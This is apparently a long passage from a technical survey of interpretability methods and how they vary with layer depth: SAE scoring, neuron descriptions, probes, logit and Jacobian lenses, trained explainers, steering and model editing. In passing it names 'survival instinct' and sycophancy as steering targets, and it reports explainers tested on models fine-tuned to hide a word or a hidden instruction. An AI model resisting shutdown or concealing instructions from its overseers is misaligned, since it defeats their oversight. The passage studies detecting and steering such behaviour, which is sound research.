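In *CE-Bench*, Gulko, Peng and Kumar (2025) scored SAEs with 16,000 features at layers 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 of the 26-layer Gemma 2 2B. The SAEs at the middle layers, 10 and 15, scored highest.

The method needs no written descriptions. GPT-4.1 wrote 5,000 pairs of short stories about 1,000 subjects, with the two stories in a pair describing opposites. In one pair, an immensely powerful computer is set against a device that can't add two numbers. Let V₁ and V₂ be the average feature activations over the two stories. The score is

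C = max |V₁ − V₂|

I = max |(V₁ + V₂) − mean of (V₁ + V₂) over all pairs|

score = C + I − 0.25 × S

where S is a measure of the SAE's sparsity. C is large if some feature responds very differently to the two stories, and I is large if some feature responds to this subject much more or less than to others.

Because both terms take the maximum, a single feature out of 16,000 determines each of them for a given pair. A layer could therefore score well with a handful of excellent features and thousands of unintelligible ones. Gulko and colleagues normalise the differences, but their worked example still has scores of about 109 and 196, so the general size of a layer's activations may also affect its score. Activation size can't be the whole explanation, since activations tend to keep growing towards the output and the scores do not.

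In a validation test, the paper's score had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the description-based scores of SAEBench, an established benchmark. But the SAEs in the depth comparison had no SAEBench scores, so the ranking of layers was not validated this way. Stories about opposites also favor layers that represent the meaning of a passage. The peak is therefore good evidence that features for contrasting subjects stand out most in the middle of this model, but weaker evidence that the average feature there is easier to describe.

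Features near the output may need intervention scoring. Paulo and colleagues warn that these scores are comparable only if the interventions are equally strong. A strong enough intervention makes almost any feature look interpretable, because the model then produces much the same words whatever the prompt. They measure strength by how far the intervention shifts the model's next-token probabilities (the average KL divergence from its normal output). Comparisons across layers should hold this shift constant, because vectors of the same length can have very different effects at different depths.

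### Neurons in current models

Several studies from late 2026 find neurons much easier to describe than the work on GPT-2 XL did. They rely on two facts about neurons in current language models. First, a neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and each sign, or pole, can have its own meaning. Second, as Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, a neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream. Changing the activation's sign therefore reverses what the neuron adds.

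The boldest estimate comes from *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal October 2026 essay by Nick Cammarata, who started the GPT-2 XL project at OpenAI and now works at Goodfire, an interpretability company. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of poles have a single main job, including those that also have minor, related uses. About 7% do two related jobs, and the remaining 2–4% are still unexplained.

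For comparison, the essay cites the GPT-2 XL project, in which the most generous measure counted about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable. In another 2023 study, by Anthropic, a rater gave the median neuron of a one-layer model 0 points out of 14, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. These figures can't be compared directly with the 90%, because the measures differ. A neuron can have one main function and still have a description that predicts its activations poorly.

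Cammarata treats the 90% as a rough guide. A footnote says it varies with depth, the threshold for counting weak activations, and what counts as a single job. One neuron in the essay first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later in training also "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". This could count as two jobs if grouped by spelling, or as one job that grew during training. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to the essay, announces a labelling study to test the 90%.

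The estimate limits how bad the late layers can be. If the audits sampled all layers evenly, a quarter of the poles came from the last quarter of the network. Even if all the poles without one main job, 10% of the total, were in that quarter, they would make up 40% of the poles there, so at least 60% would still have one main job. Depth could therefore make a considerable difference, but the late layers as a whole could not be unintelligible.

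Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used a more formal design in the companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many small MLPs, called experts. To test which activations matter, they removed the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations on each forward pass, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd.

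They then grouped each neuron's strong activations into modes of use, based on which earlier neurons drove it and which later ones depended on its output. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that far outweighed the rest. Because the grouping is not by topic, two passages that look unrelated can belong to the same mode if the neuron plays the same role in both.

To write the descriptions, Tigges and colleagues used AI agents that could run experiments. They tested the descriptions in three ways:

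- A judge used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- A judge simulated the neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting these in place of the removed activations repaired 73% of the damage to the model, as a share of the most that could be repaired.
- A model used the description to write text that made the neuron fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

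The 95% result comes from the least demanding test, for the reason EleutherAI gives about random counterexamples. A vague description is less likely to pass the simulation, because the predicted values have to work inside the model. Bills and colleagues had proposed a similar causal score but mostly used correlation because the causal score took a lot of compute. However, the 73% applies only to strong activations, and all the main figures pool the model's layers. They support the view that neurons can be described, but they don't show how scores vary by layer, so they can't replace the GPT-2 XL curve.

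The choice of text also matters. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, objects that researchers want interpretability largely for unexpected behaviour in unfamiliar situations. OpenAI acknowledged in its 2023 announcement that a description that scores well may fail on unusual text, because it only records a correlation.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, address depth more directly. Working in the Anthropic Fellows Program, they described neurons by the words their output vectors promote. Their instrument was the Jacobian lens. For a neuron at layer l with output vector w, one computes

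J(l) w, where J(l) = average of ∂h_final / ∂h(l)

and converts the result into scores for words with the unembedding matrix. Here h(l) is the residual stream at layer l and h_final is the stream at the end. The files in *jspace-lenses*, an open replication of the lens, include one such matrix for each of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, averaged over 1,000 prompts.

One neuron at layer 28 of this Llama model promotes the word "John" both when the prompt asks about the author of the fourth Gospel and when it asks about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool. An automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John. Judged by its inputs alone, the neuron looks like a mixture of religion and computer security.

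Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and concluded that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the network. If so, a researcher can compare output descriptions from layers 12 and 28 without assuming that the model represents concepts differently at each. This conclusion covers only neurons' outputs, and what activates neurons could still become more complicated with depth.

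The exceptions may well be near the input, where the Jacobian lens gave few intelligible results for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Descriptions of a unit's effect on the output may therefore be least reliable in the early layers, where descriptions of what activates it are easiest to write.

### Why late layers now look less difficult

Better describers are one likely reason. OpenAI's announcement reports that average scores rose with the capability of the model writing the descriptions, and rose again when GPT-4 thought up counterexamples and revised its description after seeing the neuron's response. In 2023 people still wrote better descriptions than GPT-4. The average scores do not show whether late layers gained more than early ones. Atkinson and Feucht describe the improvement with describer size as slow, which suggests that the agents' ability to run experiments may matter more than their size.

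A second reason is that researchers now look at a neuron's output as well as its input. OpenAI had already acknowledged in its announcement that ignoring the output was a limitation, using the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. The neuron might be preparing for a capital letter or counting sentences, and the activating text would be the same in both cases. Cammarata describes a tool that made this error with a neuron for the *Titanic*. Because the tool examined only the preceding text, it attributed unrelated functions to the neuron, which was often predicting that "boat" would come next. Such errors should be more common near the output, where layers prepare the next token. The "John" neuron, at layer 28 of 32, fits that expectation. Comparing input and output descriptions for the same neurons at every depth would show how much of the old decline these errors explain, but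 such a comparison is missing.

The threshold for weak activations has better experimental support. Huang and colleagues counted every activation above zero as firing, whereas Tigges and colleagues concentrate on the extremes. The small rise in loss after removing the weakest 92.2% of activations is good evidence for this choice. But that rise is an average over all text, and a weak activation could still matter in rare cases. Scores for descriptions that cover only strong activations also measure something narrower, so they should not be plotted on the same curve as scores for all activations.

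Newer architectures may have helped too. Bills and colleagues trained models with different activation functions and obtained higher explanation scores. In image recognition, Cammarata reports that nearly all last-layer neurons of InceptionV1 became easy to interpret after architectural changes alone. The effect of architecture is harder to isolate when comparing language models from 2023 and 2026, because GPT-2 XL and the Qwen models also differ in training data and size. Size is unlikely to make neurons indescribable, since Qwen3-32B has about twenty times as many parameters as GPT-2 XL.

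A fairly simple experiment could separate these explanations. A researcher could run both the 2023 describer and a current agent on GPT-2 XL and Qwen3-32B, at the same relative depths, and score all the descriptions on the same kinds of passages. If the decline in GPT-2 XL disappeared with the agent, the old describer would have been largely responsible. If the decline remained there but did not appear in Qwen3-32B with either describer, the model would more likely be the cause. Scoring each description twice, once on strong activations and once on all activations, would show how much the threshold contributes.

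## Reading information from a layer with probes, lenses and trained explainers

Probes, lenses and trained explainers take a layer's whole activation vector as input, whereas a written description covers one neuron or feature at a time. All three tend to work worst near the model's input, but for different reasons. Researchers fit a new probe at every layer, using labelled examples. Most lenses use a separate map from each layer to the model's output. Researchers usually train a single explainer on only a few layers, then apply it to others.

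### Why probe accuracy levels off or peaks

Probe accuracy typically rises over the early layers, then stays level or falls somewhat towards the output. The size of the rise depends on the property. Accuracy for part of speech is high from the start because the word itself mostly determines it. Probes for the answers about family relations in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* start with low accuracy, because attention must first bring the relevant names to the token position where the probe reads, and further layers must combine them.

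Accuracy plateaus largely because the residual stream carries a signal forward unless something cancels it or is much larger than it. Accuracy can therefore stay level from layer 12 to layer 20 even if the eight layers after layer 12 don't use the property.

A peak in the middle doesn't have to mean that later layers removed anything, either. Suppose a probe reads along a single direction, the two classes are equally common, and their values are normally distributed with the same spread. The best possible accuracy is then

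accuracy = Φ(g / 2s)

where g is the gap between the class averages, s is the standard deviation within each class and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The table applies this to invented values.

| Layer | Gap g | Spread s | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 1 | 84% |
| 16 | 4 | 1 | 98% |
| 24, if the gap stays the same | 4 | 2 | 84% |
| 24, if the gap doubles | 8 | 2 | 98% |

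In the third row, the signal is as large as at layer 16, but other content along the same direction has doubled the spread, so accuracy falls by 14 points even though no signal has been lost. In the last row, the layers in between have doubled the signal as well, so accuracy stays the same. The change in accuracy between two layers is therefore not a reliable measure of how much the signal has changed. Real probes combine thousands of directions and can subtract some of the unrelated content, so their accuracy should fall by less.

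A plateau shows that the property remains linearly readable at that token position, for that dataset. Showing that training put the property there requires a comparison with randomised networks, and showing that the model uses it requires an intervention such as patching.

Fitting a probe at each layer means a low score can't come from a probe that was never trained on that layer, but it requires enough labelled examples of every property. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on invented biographies of 100 people and wanted to know whether the activations held details such as a person's favourite food. They couldn't fit probes for comparison because many answers applied to only three to five people.

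### From the logit lens to the Jacobian lens

A lens needs no labels. The logit lens computes

logit lens(h_l) = softmax(W_U · norm(h_l))

where h_l is the residual stream after layer l, norm is the model's final normalisation, W_U is the unembedding matrix and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The formula skips every layer after l. It gives sensible words only if a concept at layer l already lies along the direction it will have at the output, as *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out.

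That approximation is fair a few layers from the end but poor near the beginning. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* cites evidence that the covariance of the activations (how their dimensions vary together) differs more between two layers the further apart they are. The same evidence shows that the logit lens is biased towards certain tokens, is unreliable in early layers and fails entirely on some models, including BLOOM and OPT. So OPT's layers may hold just as much information as another model's, even if the logit lens returns nonsense for OPT and clear words for the other model.

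The usual explanation is that the coordinates change from layer to layer. The documentation for the *Tuned Lens* software describes representations as possibly "rotated, shifted, or stretched" between layers. This can be consistent with Shone and Dunlap's finding that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, because concepts may keep the same directions through most of the network while the unembedding matrix expects different ones. The covariance can also change simply because later layers add new content.

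Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, corrected for such changes by fitting a matrix A_l and a constant vector b_l for each layer, while leaving the model itself unchanged:

tuned lens(h_l) = softmax(W_U · norm(A_l h_l + b_l))

Training minimizes the KL divergence between this prediction and the model's final output. The result is the best prediction of that output that such a map can make from layer l.

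But the best guess at the output may not be what the layer represents. Take the prompt "The capital of the country where sushi originated is". The model presumably has to identify Japan before it can answer "Tokyo". Even if a middle layer represents Japan, the tuned lens is trained to predict "Tokyo" from it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the paper that introduced the Jacobian lens, reports that the tuned lens tends to predict the final output and skip unstated intermediate steps like this one. Gurnee and colleagues found it less useful than even the logit lens for inspecting such steps. A plot of tuned-lens predictions could therefore show an answer several layers before the model computes it.

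The Jacobian lens replaces the fitted map with J_l, the average derivative that Shone and Dunlap applied to neurons' output vectors:

J-lens(h_l) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_l h_l))

The derivative describes how a small change at layer l alters the last layer, at the same token position or a later one. Averaging it over positions and 1,000 prompts separates a general tendency to produce a word from the way one prompt uses it. Setting J_l to the identity matrix gives the logit lens. The two lenses agree closely in the last several layers and diverge in earlier ones.

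Gurnee and colleagues tested the lens by asking Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting that hung crookedly. They read the activations partway through the word "crookedly". The lens's top words changed from "arithmetic" to "nine" to "seven" in successively deeper layers. In the final layers, these were replaced by "edly", the next piece of the word being copied. Barez and colleagues accordingly describe the lens as uninformative in the last layers, where its readings converge towards the model's output.

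### What a Jacobian lens can miss

*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) warns that an average Jacobian need not behave like any of the Jacobians being averaged. Suppose a direction at layer 5 raises the score of "Paris" in half of all contexts and lowers it equally in the other half. The average effect is zero, so the lens would not list "Paris" even though the direction affects its score in every context. Such cancellation is probably more common near the input, where more layers remain that can use the same signal differently.

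The lens can also miss information that the model is using. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in which the next word had to be an adjective. When they asked for the next word, the model answered "unacceptable", but "adjective" did not appear among the lens readings. When they asked for the part of speech instead, "adjective" or a related word appeared at three positions in the same passage. Both times, the model must have represented the part of speech, and a probe would very likely have found it. The few lens directions active at any time account for at most 10% of the variance of the activations at any layer. The lens can also identify only concepts that fit into a single token.

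*Sparse Readout Prism* shows that two lenses fitted on different text can produce different words for the same activations, even if they are otherwise identical. Anyone comparing layers or models should therefore fit all the lenses on the same text.

The Jacobian lens isn't always better than its predecessor, the logit lens. *J-Lens*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an attempted replication on GPT-2 that tested how highly each lens ranked the model's top prediction for the next token. On 60 prompts, the Jacobian lens did worse at all 11 layers tested. Its median rank for that token was in the thousands in early layers and about 5 to 38 in the last two, while the logit lens stayed between 1 and 43. The test somewhat favours the logit lens, since the Jacobian lens also averages over effects on later tokens. Still, such a large gap suggests that results from Claude may not carry over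 to small, old models.

All these lenses describe a layer by what it contributes to the output. Near the input, the residual stream holds little information beyond the current token. A lens fitted to recover input tokens would presumably work best there and worse in deeper layers, so the choice of target alone could determine whether a lens's performance rises or falls with depth.

### Are early layers unreadable?

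The Jacobian lens gave few intelligible readings in the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers, either because those layers contain nothing that words can express or because the lens misses content that is there. *R-Lens*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, tests the second possibility by changing how the lens is computed. The Jacobian is computed backwards from the last layer, and errors can build up at each step, so the earliest layers should have the largest errors.

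The R-lens simplifies the backward calculation in three places. It treats the scaling factor in each normalisation as a constant, replaces the slope of the MLP's activation function with a simpler one, and splits the credit evenly where the MLP multiplies two signals together. It does not change the model's own computation or the method for reading off words.

The comparison of the lenses used prompts with a known unspoken word, such as misspellings whose correct form the model should recognise or questions that take two steps. It scored each lens by how often that word was among the top ten readings at each layer. The R-lens did better on all but the smallest models, where it had no advantage. The gain was largest on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the biggest model tested, with 284 billion parameters.

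| Word in the prompt | Word to be found | First layer, R-lens | First layer, J-lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| sushi | Japan | 2 | 14 |
| (Michael) Jordan | basketball | 4 | 20 |
| aganst | against | 4 | never |

The tool therefore caused at least some of the blank region near the input. The post goes further and argues that the early layers clearly contain verbalizable content. The examples support this, but they don't show that the model has taken the first step of its reasoning by layer 2. "Sushi" and "Japan" often occur together, so the vector for "sushi" may promote "Japan" in any context. Many other early readings were the current token or a closely related one, such as "fifth" at the word "fourth".

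The post's causal test partly addresses this. For 30 two-step questions, the authors removed each lens's direction for the unspoken word from the activations and measured how much accuracy fell. Removing the R-lens direction usually reduced accuracy more than removing the Jacobian or logit-lens direction, even when they changed only the first half of the layers. The exceptions were two smaller mixture-of-experts models. However, the authors removed the direction at the second-to-last token of the prompt, whereas the readings in the table come from the word itself. The test therefore shows that the early directions matter, but not that the reading at "sushi" in layer 2 does.

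The choice of lens also affects where a network seems to divide into stages. When the layers of Qwen3.6-27B were compared by their lens directions, they formed roughly two or three distinct bands with the R-lens and four or five with the Jacobian lens. Boundaries found with one lens may therefore depend partly on that lens.

The paper also uses probes to estimate the earliest layer at which a lens could succeed. It trains linear classifiers to tell apart ten items of a kind, such as ten famous athletes, and takes the first layer where accuracy reaches at least 99%. The R-lens came much closer to this estimated limit than the Jacobian lens did. For landmarks, it succeeded at an earlier layer than the estimate, so the estimate is not a true limit. The paper calls the estimate crude. The threshold is also strict, because a layer where the probe reaches 97% accuracy does not count. Finally, telling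 ten athletes apart is a different task from naming the sport that one of them plays.

To reduce noise in the average, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, sorted each layer's activations into clusters and computed a Jacobian for each cluster. They then combined the Jacobians using learned weights, which mostly served to discard the clusters that gave poor readings. The resulting J++ lens also includes the R-lens changes and found intermediate steps more reliably than either of the other two lenses. But because it filters out spurious words after the reading, the share of intelligible words is not a fair way to compare it with an unfiltered lens.

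### Layer sweeps with trained explainers

Karvonen and colleagues trained their explainers, the Activation Oracles, on equal shares of activations from 25%, 50% and 75% of the network's depth, then tested them at these and other depths. On yes-or-no questions about texts, such as whether a headline concerned China, the explainers did about equally well at all three training depths. They also did well at 33% and 66%, which they had not seen in training, but much worse at 0% and 10%.

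The paper says the early drop likely occurs because these layers contain less of the relevant information, because they lie outside the explainer's training data, or both. The successes at 33% and 66% depth don't rule out the second cause, because both depths lie between trained ones, whereas 10% is 15 points below the trained range.

The method rescales each activation to match the length of the explainer's own vector at the placeholder, so the smaller size of early activations is not the cause. The cause may be their direction. *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports that the stream changes direction sharply at the first layer, whereas later layers resemble their neighbours. Activations from 0% of depth may therefore be unlike any in the explainer's training data.

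The number of token positions may also matter. These yes-or-no tests gave the explainer a single activation vector from near the end of the text. In the early layers, attention has had few chances to move information from the rest of the text to that position, so the explainer may have had almost no information to use. Providing activations from every position would test early layers more fairly, but the explainer could then reconstruct much of the text and answer from the reconstruction.

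Karvonen and colleagues also tested explainers on models fine-tuned to conceal a word, the user's gender or a hidden instruction. On all three tests, the explainers did worse at 75% of the model's depth than at 50%, a drop that their flat results across depths on the easier questions did not predict. They had trained equally on both depths, so the drop can't simply be due to less practice with the deeper layer. Perhaps the later layers already mainly represented the harmless reply that the model was about to give. Fine-tuning may also have altered the later activations more, since its changes add up from layer to layer, and the explainers had trained only on the original models.

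*Building Better Activation Oracles* trained new explainers for different layer choices. Every run used 50 million tokens and the same learning rate, and each setting was repeated with three seeds. Among single layers, layer 22, at 62% of depth, performed best. On the paper's benchmark, where 0 is chance, it scored 0.025 higher than layer 18, which is at about half of depth. An explainer that received five adjacent layers, 21 to 25, did better still, with a reported gain of 0.05, but the paper doesn't state whether that gain is relative to layer 18 or layer 22.

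These effects are modest. The original training recipe scored 0.244, and replacing one of its datasets with better questions added 0.066, more than twice the gain from moving to layer 22. The result for five layers is also ambiguous, because that explainer received five vectors per token while the others received one. The authors also found that activations from more token positions reduced invented details. Testing a single-layer explainer with five times as many positions would help show whether the extra layers matter or only the extra input. The authors recommend about 65% of depth as a simple default, but add that the best choice may differ between models and applications.

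### Separating an unreadable layer from an unfamiliar one

If an explainer scores low on a layer it wasn't trained on, the layer may not hold the information, or the explainer may be unable to interpret that layer's activations. To distinguish these cases, a researcher can train a new explainer on that layer, with the same data and number of tokens, and fit a linear probe there as well. This takes little compute for a small model. Karvonen and colleagues needed about 10 GPU-hours to train an explainer for Qwen3-8B, and *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports that most of the improvement in test scores came in the first tenth of training.

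The table shows how one might read the results for a layer where the original explainer scored low.

| Retrained explainer | Linear probe | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | The original explainer had not learned to read this layer |
| Low | High | The information is present, but this kind of training doesn't bring it out |
| Low | Low | The information is absent at this position, or neither tool can extract it |
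| High | Low | The explainer infers the answer from other content, or reads a nonlinear signal |

Linear probes are a strong baseline. *Building Better Activation Oracles* trained explainers for narrow tasks and found that they could match linear probes but never significantly outperformed them.

Comparing layers requires a scoring method that isn't distorted by an explainer's bias toward one answer. Explainers based on Qwen models often answer "No" whatever the question. On a test for sycophancy, the original explainer had an accuracy of 0.50, which is chance, but an AUROC of 0.83 based on the scores it gave to "Yes" and "No". If the tendency to answer "No" is stronger for some layers than for others, accuracy will make those layers look unreadable.

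High scores near the input need checking too, because a retrained explainer that receives early activations from every token has more or less received the text and can work out the answer itself. The benchmark in *Building Better Activation Oracles* tests for this by giving the explainer activations from identical tokens that followed different text and checking whether its answers differ as they should. Before the first layer, a token has the same vector whatever came before it, so no explainer can pass. Any rise in the score with depth must come from context that the model has added to those tokens.

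## Steering, patching and editing at different depths

Unlike probes, lenses and trained explainers, steering, patching and editing change the model's computation, and they are scored by how the output responds. These scores can differ between layers even if the model represents a concept equally well in all of them. The residual stream's norm grows with depth, so a vector of fixed length disturbs it less in later layers, and fewer layers remain to process the change.

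### Scaling the strength to the layer

In GPT-2 XL, the length (norm) of the residual stream grows by about 4.5% per layer, so it roughly quadruples between layers 8 and 40. Each layer normalises the stream before passing it to the attention and MLP, so an added vector's effect on their input depends on how long the vector is relative to the stream.

Suppose the residual stream's typical norm is 50 at layer 8 and 200 at layer 40. A steering vector of length 10 is then 20% of the stream's norm at layer 8 and 5% at layer 40. If the vector is perpendicular to the stream, adding it rotates the stream by about 11 degrees at layer 8 and 3 degrees at layer 40. This difference alone could explain a weaker steering effect at layer 40.

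The usual correction is to set the strength as a multiple of the layer's typical norm:

h′ = h + c · n(l) · v / ‖v‖

where v is the steering vector, n(l) is the typical norm at layer l, and the multiple c is the same at every layer. With c = 0.1, the added vector has length 5 at layer 8 and length 20 at layer 40. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) reports strength relative to the layer's typical norm, while *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) uses each token's own norm. The median over tokens is a good choice for n(l), because a few tokens with extreme norms barely affect it.

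Many steering studies multiply the raw mean difference by a coefficient. This difference can grow with depth, so a coefficient that works at one layer may be too weak or too strong at another. In *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), the same coefficient produced very different relative changes across layers and models, and strong interventions became especially large in later layers.

Raw steering strengths can also mislead when a variant's activations have a different scale. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) reports an activation norm of about 430 at layer 10 of a Qwen model stored at 4-bit precision, against about 50 in models at 16-bit precision. A steering vector of length 60 in the 4-bit model and one of length 7 in the 16-bit models are both about 14% of the activation norm. The paper attributes the gap to quantisation, though norms also differ widely between model families.

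Steering pushes of equal relative strength can still cause different amounts of disturbance. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, scaled every push to the norm of the activation, but used a tenth of the relative strength in Gemma 3 12B that they used in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5-9B. They then compared steering directions at a fixed level of side effect, measured as the KL divergence from the model's normal predictions on neutral sentences, much as Paulo and colleagues do for intervention scoring. Making this comparison across layers requires trying several values of c at each layer.

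Scaling does not change how many layers follow an intervention. After an early push, later layers may amplify the change or cancel it. In *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026) observed cancellation in Wav2Vec2, a 24-layer speech recogniser. They steered recordings of male speakers towards the "female" class near the start of the network. At the next layer, a probe classified almost 100% of them as female, up from 8% without steering. By the last layer, the share was 41%, compared with 40% without steering. *CircuitSteer* (2026) adds vectors at several layers to prevent this kind of cancellation.

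Steering near the output leaves the model few layers in which to recover, but its success is also less informative. Adding a "bread" vector in a late layer can make a model output "bread" almost directly, as *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) points out. This requires no reasoning about bread in the remaining layers.

### Choosing a steering layer without a full sweep

Because the best layer varies by behaviour and model, researchers usually try many layers at several strengths, then score the outputs. Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, tested a cheaper way to choose. They ranked layers by how well the examples used to build the steering vector separate along that vector. For each example, they computed its position on the line through the averages of the two classes, one with the behaviour and one without it. The separation is

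d′ = |mean₊ − mean₋| / √((var₊ + var₋) / 2)

where the means and variances are those of the positions in each class. If both classes are normally distributed with the same spread, d′ equals g/s in the formula for probe accuracy, and a d′ of 3 corresponds to 93% accuracy. Multiplying all activations by a constant leaves d′ unchanged, so it needs no correction for the growth of the stream. It also needs no further runs of the model, because the activations are already available from building the vector.

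The study covered five behaviours, such as sycophancy and hallucination, in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5-9B. A full sweep of 22 layers at five strengths took 110 steered runs for each behaviour. Steering only at the layer with the highest d′ took 5 runs, and trying the top three layers took 15. Recovery was measured relative to the best layer in the full sweep. The table shows medians over models and behaviours.

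| Task and source of the steering vector | Top layer | Best of top three |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, answer token | 83% | 97% |
| Free text, average over the response | 89% | 100% |
| Free text, last token before the response | 80% | 99% |
| Free text, last token of the response | 33% | 90% |

The method works well when the vector averages over the whole response, and trying three layers takes little more work than trying one. But it fails in some cases that the medians don't show. For survival instinct in Llama, with vectors averaged over the response, the score was 0.23 without steering and 0.76 at the best layer. The top d′ layer reached only 0.42, and trying the top three raised this to 0.50, about half of the possible gain. Steering Gemma towards hallucination at the top d′ layer had no effect when the vector came from the last response token.

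In Qwen, survival instinct scored 0.39 without steering, 0.35 when steered at the top d′ layer and 0.45 at the best layer. Recovery is −67%, but it is calculated relative to the best layer's gain over no steering, which was only 0.06 on a test of 32 prompts. The result is stronger evidence that this behaviour hardly responds to steering than that the layer was poorly chosen.

Hundia and colleagues searched only layers 10 to 31. They compared d′ with the full sweep but not with a fixed choice such as the middle layer, so it is unclear how much d′ itself contributes to the recovery. They also tried the same five multiples of the raw vector at every layer, which may have suited some layers better than others.

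A prompt's effect on activations may also indicate which layer to steer. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) measured how much a prompt that asks for a trait changes the activations at each layer. The accumulated change levelled off around the layer that earlier work had chosen for steering. In eight of nine combinations of model and trait, that layer was either the last one to add a large change or the one right after it.

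### Reading and steering can favour different layers

A layer where a probe works well can be the wrong place to steer. Bourrel and colleagues tested this in three speech recognisers, including Whisper and HuBERT. They fitted probes for speakers' sex, age and accent at every layer. Then they steered recordings from groups with more transcription errors towards groups with fewer, and counted the errors again.

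For speaker sex in Whisper, probe accuracy peaked at layer 9, while steering by the mean difference reduced errors most at layer 23 of 24. The rank correlation across layers between probe accuracy and the benefit of steering was 0.004. For speaker age in HuBERT, probe accuracy peaked at layer 13 and the benefit of steering peaked at layer 12, with a correlation of 0.64. Choosing the layer with the highest probe accuracy would have given a good steering layer for age in HuBERT but not for sex in Whisper.

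The exact position of the steering peaks is less certain because steering helped so little. In 22 selected follow-up tests, no group's error rate fell by as much as 0.7 percentage points. The added vectors also had fixed lengths rather than being scaled to each layer's norm, although the comparison used the best of several strengths. The Wav2Vec2 test is stronger evidence that probe results can be misleading. The probe showed an almost complete shift at the next layer, but the word error rate rose slightly, from 36.76% to 36.88%.

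This may be partly because probing and steering favour different directions within a layer. Suppose dimension A holds a concept's signal plus noise, and dimension B holds only the same noise. A probe that computes A − B cancels the noise and separates the classes perfectly. But the classes differ only in A, and half the squared length of a steering vector along A − B lies in B. Changing B may disturb the model without changing the concept.

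Sadeghi and Becker tested this with a series of directions,

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

where Δμ is the difference between the class averages, Σ is the covariance of the activations within the classes and I is the identity matrix. When λ is small, the direction corrects for variation within the classes, as a good probe should. When λ is large, it approaches the mean difference.

About 44% of the way through the network, the best probes in the series had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. Directions nearer the mean difference worked better for steering. For truthfulness, the best probe direction had only 21–64% of the mean difference's effect when their side effects were equal. For sentiment, the two steered about equally well, but a direction between them did better. That advantage shrank or disappeared when the same texts were used for probing and steering.

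A sweep over ten depths, three models and the two concepts found the same separation between probing and steering in 59 of 60 combinations. It is therefore not a peculiarity of one depth. The study does not show that the best *layers* differ, because it compared directions within each layer. (The authors also carried directions between models, where probes generally kept more of their performance than steering vectors did.)

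These results suggest why d′ may be a better guide than a trained probe. It measures separation along the direction that the researcher will add, whereas a probe can be accurate because it uses directions that steer poorly. Still, separation does not guarantee that steering will have an effect. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) studied models that connect image inputs to language models, and in some of them, directions that worked for reading activations did not change the output at any steering strength.

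### Causal tracing and the layer to edit

Editing changes a model's weights, and it also requires choosing a layer. To make a model answer that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, it seems natural to edit the layer that stores the original fact. Early methods such as ROME chose their layers by causal tracing, a form of activation patching. The researcher adds noise to the vectors for "Eiffel Tower" so that the model no longer gives the right answer, then restores the original activations at a few adjacent layers. If the probability of "Paris" recovers, those layers presumably carry the fact. The restored activations come from the same layers, so they already have a suitable size, but the circuits that patching identifies can be unstable in other ways.

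Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether tracing predicts successful edits. They took 652 facts that the 28-layer model GPT-J answered correctly and used ROME to edit each one at nine layers. At layer 6, ROME's default, facts with a stronger tracing effect were slightly harder to edit (correlation −0.13). At most other layers the correlation was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

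The last figure is weaker evidence against tracing than it seems. The average edit score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so most of the variance probably comes from failures there, which left little for tracing to explain. The experiment does show that a fact can be easy to overwrite at a layer where tracing does not find it. Each layer's average edit success was a better guide to choosing where to edit than the trace of the individual fact.

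A later paper, *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025), goes further, showing that an edit can succeed at a place with no special connection to the behaviour, so success does not by itself show where the behaviour is stored. Wang and Veitch optimised changes to 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads to make its answers more truthful. Editing heads selected by probes worked about as well as fine-tuning the whole model, but so did editing heads chosen at random. When they edited single heads, five of 24 chosen at random were as effective, and none of the five had high probe accuracy.

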